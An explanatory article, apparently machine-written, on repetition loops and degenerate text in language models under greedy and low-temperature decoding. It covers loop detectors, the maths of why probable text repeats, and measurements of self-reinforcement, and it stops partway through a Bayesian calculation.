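# Repetition loops and degenerate text in language models under greedy and low-temperature decoding

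## How a language model picks words, and what counts as a loop

A repetition loop is a failure in which a language model keeps repeating a phrase, sentence or line of reasoning, usually until the output reaches a preset length limit. Researchers class it as a form of text degeneration, meaning output that becomes repetitive, bland or incoherent even though the model predicts ordinary text well. Loops are most common when the program choosing each word always or nearly always picks the most likely one.

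Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give a typical example in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on over 100 million words of Wikipedia, then gave it the start of a passage about a lunar crater. The model continued with a fluent sentence about the crater's age, then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence for the rest of the printed sample. Human writers almost never repeat whole sentences back to back. The rate in the Wikipedia training text is 0.02%, so the model can hardly have learned to do this from its examples.

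### One step of generation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network reads all the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate procedure, the sampler, then picks one token. The program appends that token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. It stops when the sampler picks an end-of-text token or when the text reaches the length limit.

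Because each chosen token becomes part of the next input, a repeated phrase can raise its own probability, an effect known as self-reinforcement.

Most samplers have a setting called temperature, written *T*, which divides the logits before the softmax. For a token with logit *u*ᵢ the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far ends in "The South Crater is located on the", and suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with invented logits of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. At temperature 0.5 the logits double to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation.

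| Token | Logit | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| southern | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.995% |
| northern | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.005% |
| far | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | under 0.000001% |

Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. The odds of "southern" over "northern" are under 3 to 1 at temperature 1, about 7 to 1 at 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 at 0.1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the top token every time instead, which is called greedy decoding.

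Greedy decoding makes no random choices, so the same input should always give the same output, though in practice small differences between runs can occur. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran one model greedily five times from the same text and got two different continuations. Determinism alone does not force a loop, because the network reads the whole text so far, and a text with ten copies of a sentence is a different input from a text with one. The sentence continues to repeat after the tenth copy only if the model still gives its tokens the highest probability.

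Greedy decoding also does not always find the most probable text overall. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the most probable first token can lead to a less probable text. If one token has probability 0.5 and its best successor 0.4, the pair scores 0.20. Another pair with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9 scores 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it has already chosen the first token. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) notes that the method keeps only one candidate sequence. Beam search keeps several, extending each by one token at every step and retaining those with the highest total probability. It still cannot guarantee the most probable text, because there are far too many possible texts to check.

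Plain sampling, also called pure sampling, draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of searching for probable text. With the numbers above at temperature 1, "far" would come up about one time in eleven. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening of a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 candidates repeated the Spanish name of a Mexican university over and over, while plain sampling produced gibberish about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Most samplers now in use fall between these extremes. Nucleus sampling, for instance, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share.

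Training fixes the network's parameters, but the sampler is a separate, small piece of code whose settings a user can change with every request. The same network can therefore loop for one user and work well for another, so developers publish recommended settings with their models. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, recommends a temperature of 0.6 for its Qwen3 models when they write out their reasoning, and tells users not to use greedy decoding because it can cause "endless repetitions".

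### Rules for detecting a loop

A person can spot the South Crater loop at a glance, but a researcher with thousands of outputs needs a rule that a program can apply. There is no standard rule. Holtzman and colleagues looked for a phrase of at least two tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the very end of the text. Pipis and colleagues flagged an output if any string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*) required a block of 5 to 40 tokens, repeated verbatim at least three times at the end. Chen and Wang (2026, *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*) use a rule that also sets a minimum total length.

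| Detector | Repeated unit | Repeats required | Position | Length limit of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues | 2 tokens or more | 3 in a row | end of text | 200 tokens |
| Pipis and colleagues | 30 tokens | 20 | anywhere | 30,000 tokens (reasoning models) |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | 5 to 40 tokens | 3 in a row | end of text | 1,536 tokens (main tests) |
| Chen and Wang | 4 tokens or more | 5 in a row, covering at least 60 tokens | anywhere | 3,000 tokens |

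These rules disagree even on easy cases, such as the South Crater loop that opens this section. The repeated sentence is 14 tokens long, counting the full stop, because Xu and colleagues' model works with whole words. Three copies at the end of a text satisfy the rules of Holtzman and Lazaridis, while Chen and Wang's rule requires five. The rule of Pipis and colleagues requires a 30-token string to appear 20 times, which would take at least 296 tokens of this repeated sentence. Xu and colleagues generated only 200 tokens, so their example doesn't count as a loop under that rule.

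Pipis and colleagues used a strict rule because they studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer, and mathematical working often reuses the same expressions. They also tried a looser rule, a 10-token string appearing 10 times, on answers to problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Under greedy decoding, the share of looping answers from the model QwQ-32B went from 4% under the strict rule to 49% under the loose one. They read the answers that only the loose rule had caught and found that nearly all were false alarms. The choice of rule also changes how models compare. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on text that QwQ-32B wrote, looped in 30% of answers under the strict rule, about seven times QwQ-32B's rate, and in 84% under the loose one, less than twice QwQ-32B's rate.

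Which of two loop detectors is stricter can depend on the kind of repetition in the sample, so no fixed factor converts one detector's counts into the other's. Lazaridis and colleagues compared their detector with one from the company Liquid AI, first on 81 outputs that human reviewers had labelled without seeing either program's results. The reviewers found repetition in 44 of them. The detector of Lazaridis and colleagues caught 36 of those 44, with five false alarms, and Liquid AI's caught 26, with one. Liquid AI's detector flagged fewer outputs in that sample, but on 400 outputs from a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, it flagged 181 and the other flagged 74.

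The measured loop rate also depends on which part of the text is checked and how long the text can be. A rule that checks only the end of a text misses loops that ended earlier, and a loop is far more likely to start under a limit of 30,000 tokens than under a limit of 200. Loop rates are therefore comparable within a study that keeps its detector, prompts and length limit fixed. Between studies, readers can compare the direction of an effect, such as whether loops become rarer as temperature rises, but not the percentages.

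### Loops that change their wording

All four rules in the table detect verbatim loops, in which a model repeats a string of tokens that has already appeared in its context (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Repeat Yourself*). These rules can miss loops whose wording changes slightly each time. For example, Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans". Each had a different number in front, so a search for identical strings would miss the repetition. To catch such loops, the researchers added a second rule that removes the list markers and checks for four identical lines in a row.

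Other loops repeat hardly any exact wording. Pipis and colleagues describe OpenThinker3-1.5B working on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model repeatedly makes the same error, reaches a contradiction, and restarts its analysis. In a non-verbatim loop like this one, the model repeats a step in different words. String searches can't reliably find such loops, so most published loop rates omit them and understate how often models get stuck.

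The two kinds of loop can be stages of a single failure. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) took the network's internal numbers for each sentence a reasoning model wrote and used them to sort the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. In the loop they plot, the text starts cycling through the same few groups while the wording still varies, and exact repetition begins later. If that order holds generally, a detector that looks for exact repetition will catch the loop only well after the reasoning has stopped making progress. Duan and colleagues found this pattern in loops made of statements. They report that loops made of digits tend to start differently, when a long calculation, such as a square root to hundreds of places, fills the recent text with repeating figures.

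### Three places where the failure could lie

The failure could lie in the sampler, in the probability landscape (the next-token probabilities that the trained network assigns across all possible preceding texts), or in some agent or character that the text expresses. Researchers lean toward different explanations. For example, *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that treats loops as more than a surface problem of decoding.

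A loop depends on both the network's probabilities and the sampler, so their effects are hard to separate. Chen and Wang give the exact relation. As long as a loop continues, its next tokens are known in advance, so the probability of one more copy is the product of the probabilities that the sampler gives to each token in it. Suppose the network gives every token in a 14-token sentence a probability of 99%. Greedy decoding turns each 99% into a certainty, so the sentence repeats. Under plain sampling, the probability of at least one more copy is 87%, and the probability of at least ten is 24%.

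An experiment can still separate the effects of the network and the sampler by changing one and holding the other fixed. There would be strong evidence that the sampler was at fault if, with the same network and preceding text, a different sampler ended the loop and produced text with no other defect. The evidence would also be strong if the network assigned good text a higher probability than the loop but the decoder failed to find it. Holtzman and colleagues call this a search error, but their measurements are evidence against it because GPT-2 assigned a lower average probability per token to human text than to text produced by beam search.

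If loops depend on the network as well as the sampler, changing the network while keeping the sampler fixed should make some loops appear or disappear. Pipis and colleagues tested this on a single example by cutting off one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers just before its final loop and having two models continue it under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in all five attempts. QwQ-32B, which had generated the text the smaller model was trained on, never looped, although one of its two distinct continuations reached a wrong answer. Lazaridis and colleagues also kept the sampler fixed and altered small parts of the four Gemma 4 networks. Detected loops then fell from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs on prompts and random seeds held back for testing. A different sampler might also have prevented loops in the original networks, but both results show that the sampler alone does not determine whether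 a loop occurs.

An agent or character is harder to test for. Duan and colleagues describe a model as "unable to derive a solution yet unwilling to terminate". This is an intentional description, meaning one that explains behaviour by beliefs, desires or aims, and it may only be shorthand. To be more than shorthand, it would have to predict something that the token probabilities and the sampler don't explain. It might predict, for example, that loops depend on the personality a prompt sets up, or on whether continuing serves a goal that also shows in the model's other behaviour. Models without a trained character also loop, which is evidence against the idea that an agent or character explains loops. One of these is the South Crater model, which learned only to continue Wikipedia articles.

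An example from the largest Gemma 4 model is harder to interpret. While trying to list the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, it wrote "I am looping", promised to list the titles correctly, and kept looping. The model may have detected its failure but been unable to stop. It is equally possible that the sentence was a stock phrase of self-correction that had become part of the loop. A useful test would be to add or delete the sentence at the same point in the text and measure whether this changes how likely the model is to leave the loop.

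## Mathematical reasons why the most probable text repeats

Even a perfect language model would produce unnatural text if a program always chose its most probable output. By analogy, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with 100 heads, so nearly every run has close to 60 heads, and roughly 97% have between 50 and 70.

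Greedy decoding from a perfect model of this coin would give heads every time, while plain sampling would give realistic runs. The coin has no memory, so the repeated heads do not come from self-reinforcement. They occur because heads is the most probable outcome at every step. In language, the most probable next word changes with the preceding words. The coin therefore explains why the most probable text can differ greatly from typical text, but not why it should repeat a phrase.

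### When the most probable text is empty

In machine translation, the most probable output is often empty. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) examined a network that translated 2,169 English sentences into German. Beam search is not guaranteed to find the most probable translation, so they wrote a search that is. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. The search can therefore drop a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far.

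For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 30.3 for beam search with ten candidates and 29.3 for greedy decoding. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, which improved its output.

Short outputs have an advantage because their probability is the product of fewer token probabilities. If each token of a 20-token translation has a probability of 80%, the whole translation has a probability of only 1.2%. An empty translation consists of just the end-of-text token, so it is more probable if the network gives that token a probability of 2% at the start. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiments, the empty translation was therefore the most probable output for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. When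 they excluded every translation shorter than a quarter of its source, many of the results were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source.

Unlike the all-heads run, these empty translations result partly from errors in the learned probabilities. Human translators almost never produce one, so an accurate model would give it a tiny probability. The rate of empty translations also depends heavily on the network and its training. In a larger network that Stahlberg and Byrne tested, the empty translation was the most probable output for 25.8% of sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that the rate fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero, after adding machine-made translation pairs to the training data and dropping label smoothing. Label smoothing trains the network to reserve a little probability for every token, including the one that ends the text.

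Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue a story about unicorns. Beam search with 32 candidates produced a loop, but with 64 or more the model stopped immediately after the prompt. The loop was therefore only the most probable output that the narrower search found, not the most probable output overall. Searching for probable text leads to loops or to very short outputs, depending on how wide the search is.

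### Do people avoid the obvious?

Holtzman and colleagues suggest another reason why human text is not the most probable text. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation imply that speakers avoid stating the obvious. If so, good writing regularly departs from the most predictable next word. They add that this is hard for a model trained to predict one word at a time to capture, because it does not represent the text as a whole. They therefore doubt that larger networks trained in the same way would solve the problem.

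Their measurements fit the conjecture but give it little support. The geometric mean of GPT-2's probability per token, converted from their perplexity scores, was about 68% for text from beam search and 8% for human text. But the coin shows a gap in the same direction, with 60% per toss for the all-heads run and 51% for a typical run, even though coin tosses involve no effort to avoid the obvious. Typical text from any varied source will be less predictable than the most predictable text that source could produce.

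GPT-2's own plain samples, which are a better comparison, averaged only about 4% probability per token, half the figure for human text. If people avoided the obvious more than the model did, the model should assign human text a lower probability than those samples. This result doesn't refute the conjecture, because one odd random choice can disrupt the rest of a sample and lower its average. Grice's maxims may still explain why people so rarely repeat a whole sentence, but they don't explain why a model trained on people's writing gives a repeated sentence such a high probability.

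### How long a loop lasts

A simple calculation shows how the network's probabilities and the temperature combine. Suppose a model has just finished a phrase and has two options: to repeat it, with probability *q*, or to move on, with probability 1 − *q*. Suppose also that these probabilities stay the same after every copy. Sampling at temperature *T* raises both to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1, so the odds of repeating become

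$$r = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/T}$$

The probability of another copy is then *r*/(1 + *r*) and the probability of leaving is 1/(1 + *r*). The expected number of further copies is their ratio, *r*. For example, if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, the expected number at temperature 0.5 is 1.5² = 2.25.

| Probability of repeating | Alternatives | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.2 | Greedy |
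|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | one, at 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 | 9.5 billion | endless |
| 0.6 | one, at 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.6 | endless |
| 0.4 | one, at 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.4 | six, at 0.1 each | 0.67 | 2.7 | 171 | endless |

If the model gives repeating a phrase a probability of 0.6 each time, plain sampling produces one or two extra copies on average, while greedy decoding repeats the phrase endlessly. At 0.99, changing the sampler helps much less, because even plain sampling produces 99 extra copies on average. If repeating has a probability of 0.4 and a single alternative has 0.6, greedy decoding never repeats the phrase, but plain sampling sometimes does. Lowering the temperature can therefore make repetition more or less likely, depending on how probable repeating is compared with the alternatives.

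The last row shows that repeating can be the most probable single choice even when the model gives a total of 60% to moving on. There is only one way to repeat a phrase exactly, but there are usually many ways to say something new. If six new continuations share the 60% equally, each gets 10%, which is less than the 40% for repeating. Pipis and colleagues produced low-temperature loops of a related kind in a graph task whose correct step was hard to learn.

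In a real loop, the model can leave at any token, not just at the end of a phrase. At low temperature, nearly all exits happen at the token whose logit has the smallest lead over the next-highest logit. If the leads in a three-token loop are 4, 3 and 1, the chances of leaving at those tokens at temperature 0.2 are about 2 in a billion, 3 in 10 million and 7 in 1,000. In general, the chance of leaving during one cycle is close to exp(−Δ/*T*), where Δ is the smallest lead. The Arrhenius law in chemistry, which describes how fast molecules cross an energy barrier, has the same form.

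*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested this formula on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two small, older models. Greedy decoding ended in a loop for 37 of 40 prompts on each model. At low temperature, the chance of escape approached the predicted value. The fit left out loops that were easy to escape at every temperature tested, so it mainly describes persistent loops.

The calculation in the table also assumes that the probability of repeating stays constant, but in measurements it usually rises with each copy. If it rises quickly enough, the loop may never end. Suppose the chance of leaving is 1/4 after the first copy, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third, and so on. The loop could end after any copy, but the probability that it never ends is exactly one half. If the chance of leaving instead levels off at a value above zero, the loop is certain to end eventually.

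Chen and Wang therefore distinguish a loop that the sampler could leave at some point from one that will end with probability 1. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* concludes that none of the loops in its tests would be permanent if generation had no length limit. They can still outlast any practical limit, as the 9.5 billion copies in the table suggest.

### Why a finite machine must cycle

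There is also a proof that greedy decoding must eventually end or repeat itself, whatever the network has learned. It applies when the network's input is a sliding window of fixed length, which drops the oldest token as each new one arrives. With two possible tokens and a window of three, for example, there are only eight possible windows, so text that doesn't end must return to an earlier window within eight steps. Greedy decoding then picks the same next token as before, which leads to the same next window, and the text cycles from then on. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves this for any window length and calls looping a direct consequence of it.

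The proof is correct, but it can't explain the short loops that people see. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) gives about 10⁹⁶³² possible moves from one window to the next for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Dividing by the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens leaves about 10⁹⁶²⁸ windows, and the proof only guarantees a cycle within about that many steps. Even if each window's successor were chosen at random, the first return to an old window would typically take about the square root of that number of steps, or 10⁴⁸¹⁴. The loops in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M had median lengths of 23 and 22 tokens.

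Most loops start before the context window is full. The South Crater loop of Xu and colleagues began within the first 250 tokens, while their model could read up to 1,536, so the input kept growing and the network never received the same one twice. The model looped because its predictions after five copies of the sentence were nearly the same as after six. This similarity is a property of the learned probabilities and can't be derived by counting the possible windows.

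Zekri and colleagues also offer an explanation of loops at temperatures above zero. They treat the model as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and take the text in the context window as the state. This chain settles into a stationary distribution, a fixed set of long-run probabilities for its states, whatever the prompt. They suggest that reaching this distribution sends the model into a deterministic loop.

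The idea that loops appear when a model, treated as a Markov chain, settles into its stationary distribution fits poorly with an experiment from the same paper. A tiny model trained on a sequence of zeros and ones settled in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1, but had still not settled after a million steps at temperature 0.2. If settling caused loops, they should appear sooner at high temperatures, but in practice they are more common at low temperatures. The tiny model's stationary distribution was also spread almost evenly over the states seen in training, rather than concentrated on a single loop. A better reading is that a loop is a small group of states that the chain takes a very long time to leave.

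If a network effectively used only the last few tokens, there would be far fewer windows, and short cycles would be easy to explain. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, tested models limited to short windows. With a two-token window and greedy decoding, between 22% and 70% of random starts ended in one token repeated forever, depending on the model. With a 16-token window, this never happened in four of the six models, and it happened in at most 10% of cases in a fifth model. Results for very short windows may therefore not carry over to longer ones. The test ignored cycles of more than one token, so it doesn't show that wider windows prevent loops.

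### The one-word model and "high inflow"

In the best-known mathematical theory of repetition, *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020), Fu, Lam and colleagues begin with a model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. They conclude that language itself causes repetition, because too many words have the same likely successor. For instance, "of", "in" and "on" often lead to "the", which the theory calls a high-inflow word. Text keeps returning to such words, and each time it may continue the same way as before.

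To make this precise, they write the model as a table *B*, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that word *j* follows word *i*. The vocabulary has *n* words, and ζ is the share of entries above zero, so each word has ζ*n* possible successors on average. Their measure of repetition is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Multiplying *B* by itself gives the probabilities for longer paths. The diagonal entries of *B*²ᵏ are the probabilities that the text is back at its starting word after 2*k* steps, which includes going round a *k*-word loop twice. The trace, tr, adds these entries up, and the division averages over the possible paths. Under greedy decoding each word has only one successor, so ζ*n* is 1. If there is a loop, the terms of the sum don't shrink and *R* is infinite.

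The high-inflow argument comes from an upper bound on *R*. Under a technical condition on the table,

$$R \le \frac{\lVert B^2 \rVert_*}{\min_i \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\zeta n - \text{row}_i) + (\zeta n - \text{col}_i)\right]}$$

where rowᵢ and colᵢ are the sums of the *i*-th row and column of *B*², and the numerator measures the overall size of *B*². The column sum is large if many words lead to word *i* within two steps. It makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher. But raising an upper bound on repetition doesn't prove that repetition itself increases, just as raising a speed limit doesn't prove that cars go faster. The claim about high-inflow words therefore needs evidence from experiments.

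Fu and colleagues tested whether high-inflow word pairs cause repetition by merging pairs such as "involved in" into single words before training. In their Wikipedia experiment, repeated snippets made up 92% of the text under greedy decoding and 29% with merged words and temperature sampling. Most of that drop came from changing the decoding method, since nucleus sampling without merging reached 32%. When people scored 120 texts from each method for repetition, the results were nearly the same, at 3.40 for merging and 3.38 for nucleus sampling.

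Later experiments suggest that the cause is repetition in the training data rather than inflow. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) compared three versions of the merging method. Merging all high-inflow pairs affected 31.1% of the words in the training data. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that also repeat in the training data worked about as well, but merging the same number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random didn't help. High-inflow words therefore seem to matter only where they overlap with repetition in the training data.

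Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, reached a similar result with a different method. The study also used greedy decoding with a two-token window and recorded each model's most common final token. This token had very high inflow in 12 of 13 models. But common words nearly always have high inflow, so the study compared each model's token with 50 others of similar frequency. In that comparison, the final token stood out in only one model.

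The same study also casts doubt on the idea that language alone causes repetition. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and were trained on the same text, yet 43% of the starts ended in one endlessly repeated token in Pythia, against 5% in GPT-Neo. Something other than training text and model size must explain the gap, though the models also differ in other ways, such as their training schedules. The window was so short that the result may not apply to ordinary generation.

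The main objection to the one-word model is that real networks use much more context. Xu and colleagues raise it, noting that a phrase becomes more probable as copies of it accumulate, which can't happen in a model that uses only the last word. Their South Crater sentence, for example, contains both "the southern edge" and "the northern highlands". A greedy one-word model always follows "the" with the same word, so it could not produce or repeat that sentence.

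Fu and colleagues extend their theory to networks that use longer contexts. They treat the effect of the earlier words as a small random disturbance to the table *B* at each step, and prove that *R* changes little if the disturbances are independent and average to zero. Self-reinforcement breaks both assumptions, because each copy pushes the probability of the next one in the same direction. The theory helps explain how loops could arise without any memory, but it leaves out the effect that makes them so persistent in real models.

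### Text that never ends

A loop is endless only if the decoder never picks the end-of-text token. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that common samplers can run forever even with a consistent model, meaning one for which plain sampling has zero probability of running forever. A model is consistent if the end token's probability always stays above some fixed positive minimum. If that probability is 1% at every step, for example, the chance that plain sampling is still going after 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

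Greedy decoding, beam search, nucleus sampling and top-*k* sampling (which draws only from the *k* most probable tokens) all discard some tokens at each step. If the end token is always among those discarded, the text can't end. To prove that this is possible, Welleck and colleagues constructed a small network that always ranks the end token last. Text sampled from the network's full distribution ends with probability 1, but text from any method that drops at least the lowest-ranked token never ends. The proof doesn't show that every trained model behaves this way.

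They then looked for the problem in trained models. After further training on Wikipedia, the smallest GPT-2 failed to finish 37.91% of its texts within 500 tokens under greedy decoding. They also tested two older types of network with a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of any training example. Greedy decoding failed to finish 12.35% of texts with one type and 1.53% with the other. Plain sampling always finished. Top-k and nucleus sampling failed in at most 0.13% of cases, even with settings that discarded most tokens. A finite test can't prove that a text would never have ended, but the human-written texts in the data were far shorter than these limits.

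Under greedy decoding, if the end token is never the most probable token and the network reads a fixed window, the finite-state argument implies that the text must eventually cycle. With random sampling, text can also continue indefinitely without repeating, so a failure to stop isn't always a loop.

Welleck and colleagues proposed two remedies. One keeps the end token among the candidates at every step of top-k or nucleus sampling. The other changes the network so that the end token's probability rises with every step until it is the most probable token, which also works for greedy decoding. With this change, GPT-2 finished all its texts within the length limit, but it predicted ordinary text less well, and its perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25. Neither remedy prevents repetition before the end. A continuation about the Chinese poet Du Fu still repeated "of the Order" and "of the Republic"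 many times before it stopped at "the British Empire".

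## Measurements of how repetition raises its own probability

The calculation of loop lengths assumed that a phrase is equally likely to recur after every copy. Researchers can test this assumption by feeding the network a passage that already repeats and reading off the probability of each token. This method involves no sampling, so any effect comes from the learned probabilities.

In an early test, Holtzman and colleagues reported that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition, which they called a positive feedback loop. They saw this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including phrases drawn at random. Xu and colleagues noted that this work lacked statistics across many sentences, and set out to provide them.

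### Three measures of self-reinforcement

Xu and colleagues used the model that produced the South Crater loop. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles outside the model's training data, 1,000 from a collection of books, and 1,000 strings of words drawn at random from the vocabulary. They repeated each sentence or string up to 100 times and compared the probability of each token in the later copies with its probability in the first copy.

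One of their examples is the sentence "I love oranges", which has four tokens with the full stop. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | First copy | Second copy | Rose? | Top choice in second copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5% | 4% | no | no |
| love | 2% | 30% | yes | no |
| oranges | 1% | 70% | yes | yes |
| . | 30% | 90% | yes | yes |

The first measure is the average token probability, which in this example rises from 9.5% to 48.5%. The second is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first copy, which is three out of four (75%). The third, the winner rate, is the share of tokens that both rose in probability and are the model's top choice, which is 50%. Greedy decoding would not repeat this sentence yet, because "I" is not the most probable token at the start.

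In all three sets of sentences, more than 90% of token probabilities rose after a single earlier occurrence of the sentence. All three measures kept rising as the copies accumulated, then levelled off. The 90% figure counts even tiny increases, so the winner rate is a better indicator of loops. But a high winner rate does not guarantee a loop, because every token in the sentence has to win. If each token in a 14-token sentence had a 95% chance of winning, independently of the others, all 14 would win only 49% of the time.

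The probabilities of the random strings rose too, so the effect does not require grammar or meaning, though it was weaker than for real sentences. Xu and colleagues also split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, and the likelier groups reached higher average probabilities and winner rates. Part of this advantage may come from their higher starting probabilities. It still matters for loops, because greedy decoding tends to produce sentences to which the model already assigns high probability.

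Xu and colleagues repeated sentences by hand instead of studying real loops because real loops often contain stray tokens or small changes, which make it hard to compare copies token by token. They also wanted to test sentences that the model would never write. They did check the South Crater loop, where the probability of the word "located" rose with almost every copy.

### Results on newer models

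In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on eleven OPT and LLaMA models, with 125 million to 65 billion parameters, and found the same effect. In one example, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 3% to almost 100%. The probability of repeated random strings also approached 100%, which it had not done in the earlier study. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models and more training text explain the difference. However, they list the earlier model at 150 million parameters, while Xu and colleagues report 750 million, so the gap in size was smaller than Yan and colleagues assumed.

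Chen and Wang extended the measurement to 200 repetitions of English and Chinese sentences on eleven open models released in 2024 and 2025, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Phi-4-mini. After one earlier copy, the median token had a probability above 95% in every model. After 200 repetitions, the odds of continuing the loop at the median token ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

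If every token in a 14-token sentence had the median odds, the chance of leaving the loop during the next copy under plain sampling would be about 3% in the Llama model and about 1 in 5 million in the Gemma model. Loops often break at the least probable token, so Chen and Wang also counted the copies needed before every token in a sentence reached 90% probability. For half of the sentences, this took between 5 and 71 copies, depending on the model.

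All eleven models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the results do not show how strong the effect is in the largest models of 2026.

### What a repetition reinforces

Self-reinforcement can occur even when only two tokens repeat. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a random string fixed and replaced all the others with new random tokens in every copy. When the two tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about zero to 40% within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 20%, and the distance hardly mattered. This may help explain loops that change their wording, since a few recurring words could lead the model back to the same step, but the experiment did not test such loops directly.

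The effect also depends on where the model makes its prediction. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a noun up to 30 times. When three models made their prediction right after the block of nouns, the probability of the same noun rose and levelled off by about 20 copies. Wang also tested 13 models with a full stop and a new opening, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", added after the block. There, the noun's probability rose at first and then fell as copies were added. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it averaged 22% after 3 copies and 6.5% after 30.

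Wang reports a fall in all 13 models, but measures it from each word's highest value, so the measured fall can never be negative. The average curve peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models, which is better evidence of a fall. Repetition therefore seems mainly to make models more likely to continue a pattern, rather than making a word more likely everywhere.

### Is the rise an error?

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue that the standard training objective leads models to give too much probability to repeated tokens, even when the preceding text was written by people. Their model had the same network design as Xu and colleagues'. On human-written text, its top choice for the next token had already appeared in the preceding 128 tokens 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the token that actually came next.

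The gap between 62% and 49% doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong, because even a perfect model's top choices can be less varied than real text, as with the biased coin. If "the" has a probability of 30% and hundreds of rarer words share the rest, "the" is the correct top choice even though it is usually not the next word. Common words are also likely to have appeared recently. A fairer test would add up the probability the model gives to all recent words and compare that total with 49%.

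A rise in probability after repetition can also be good prediction. After twenty identical lines in a log file or a song, a sensible reader expects a twenty-first. Suppose one text in a million comes from a source that repeats its last line 95% of the time. Suppose that in all other texts a line follows itself 0.02% of the time, the rate for sentences in the Wikipedia data. By Bayes' rule, each repeat multiplies the odds that the source is a repeating one by 0.95/0.0002, or 4,750. If *w*ₙ is the probability of a repeating source after *n* repeats, then

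$$\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = 10^{-6} \times 4750^{\,n}, \qquad P(\text{another copy}) = 0.95\,w_n + 0.0002\,(1-w_n)$$

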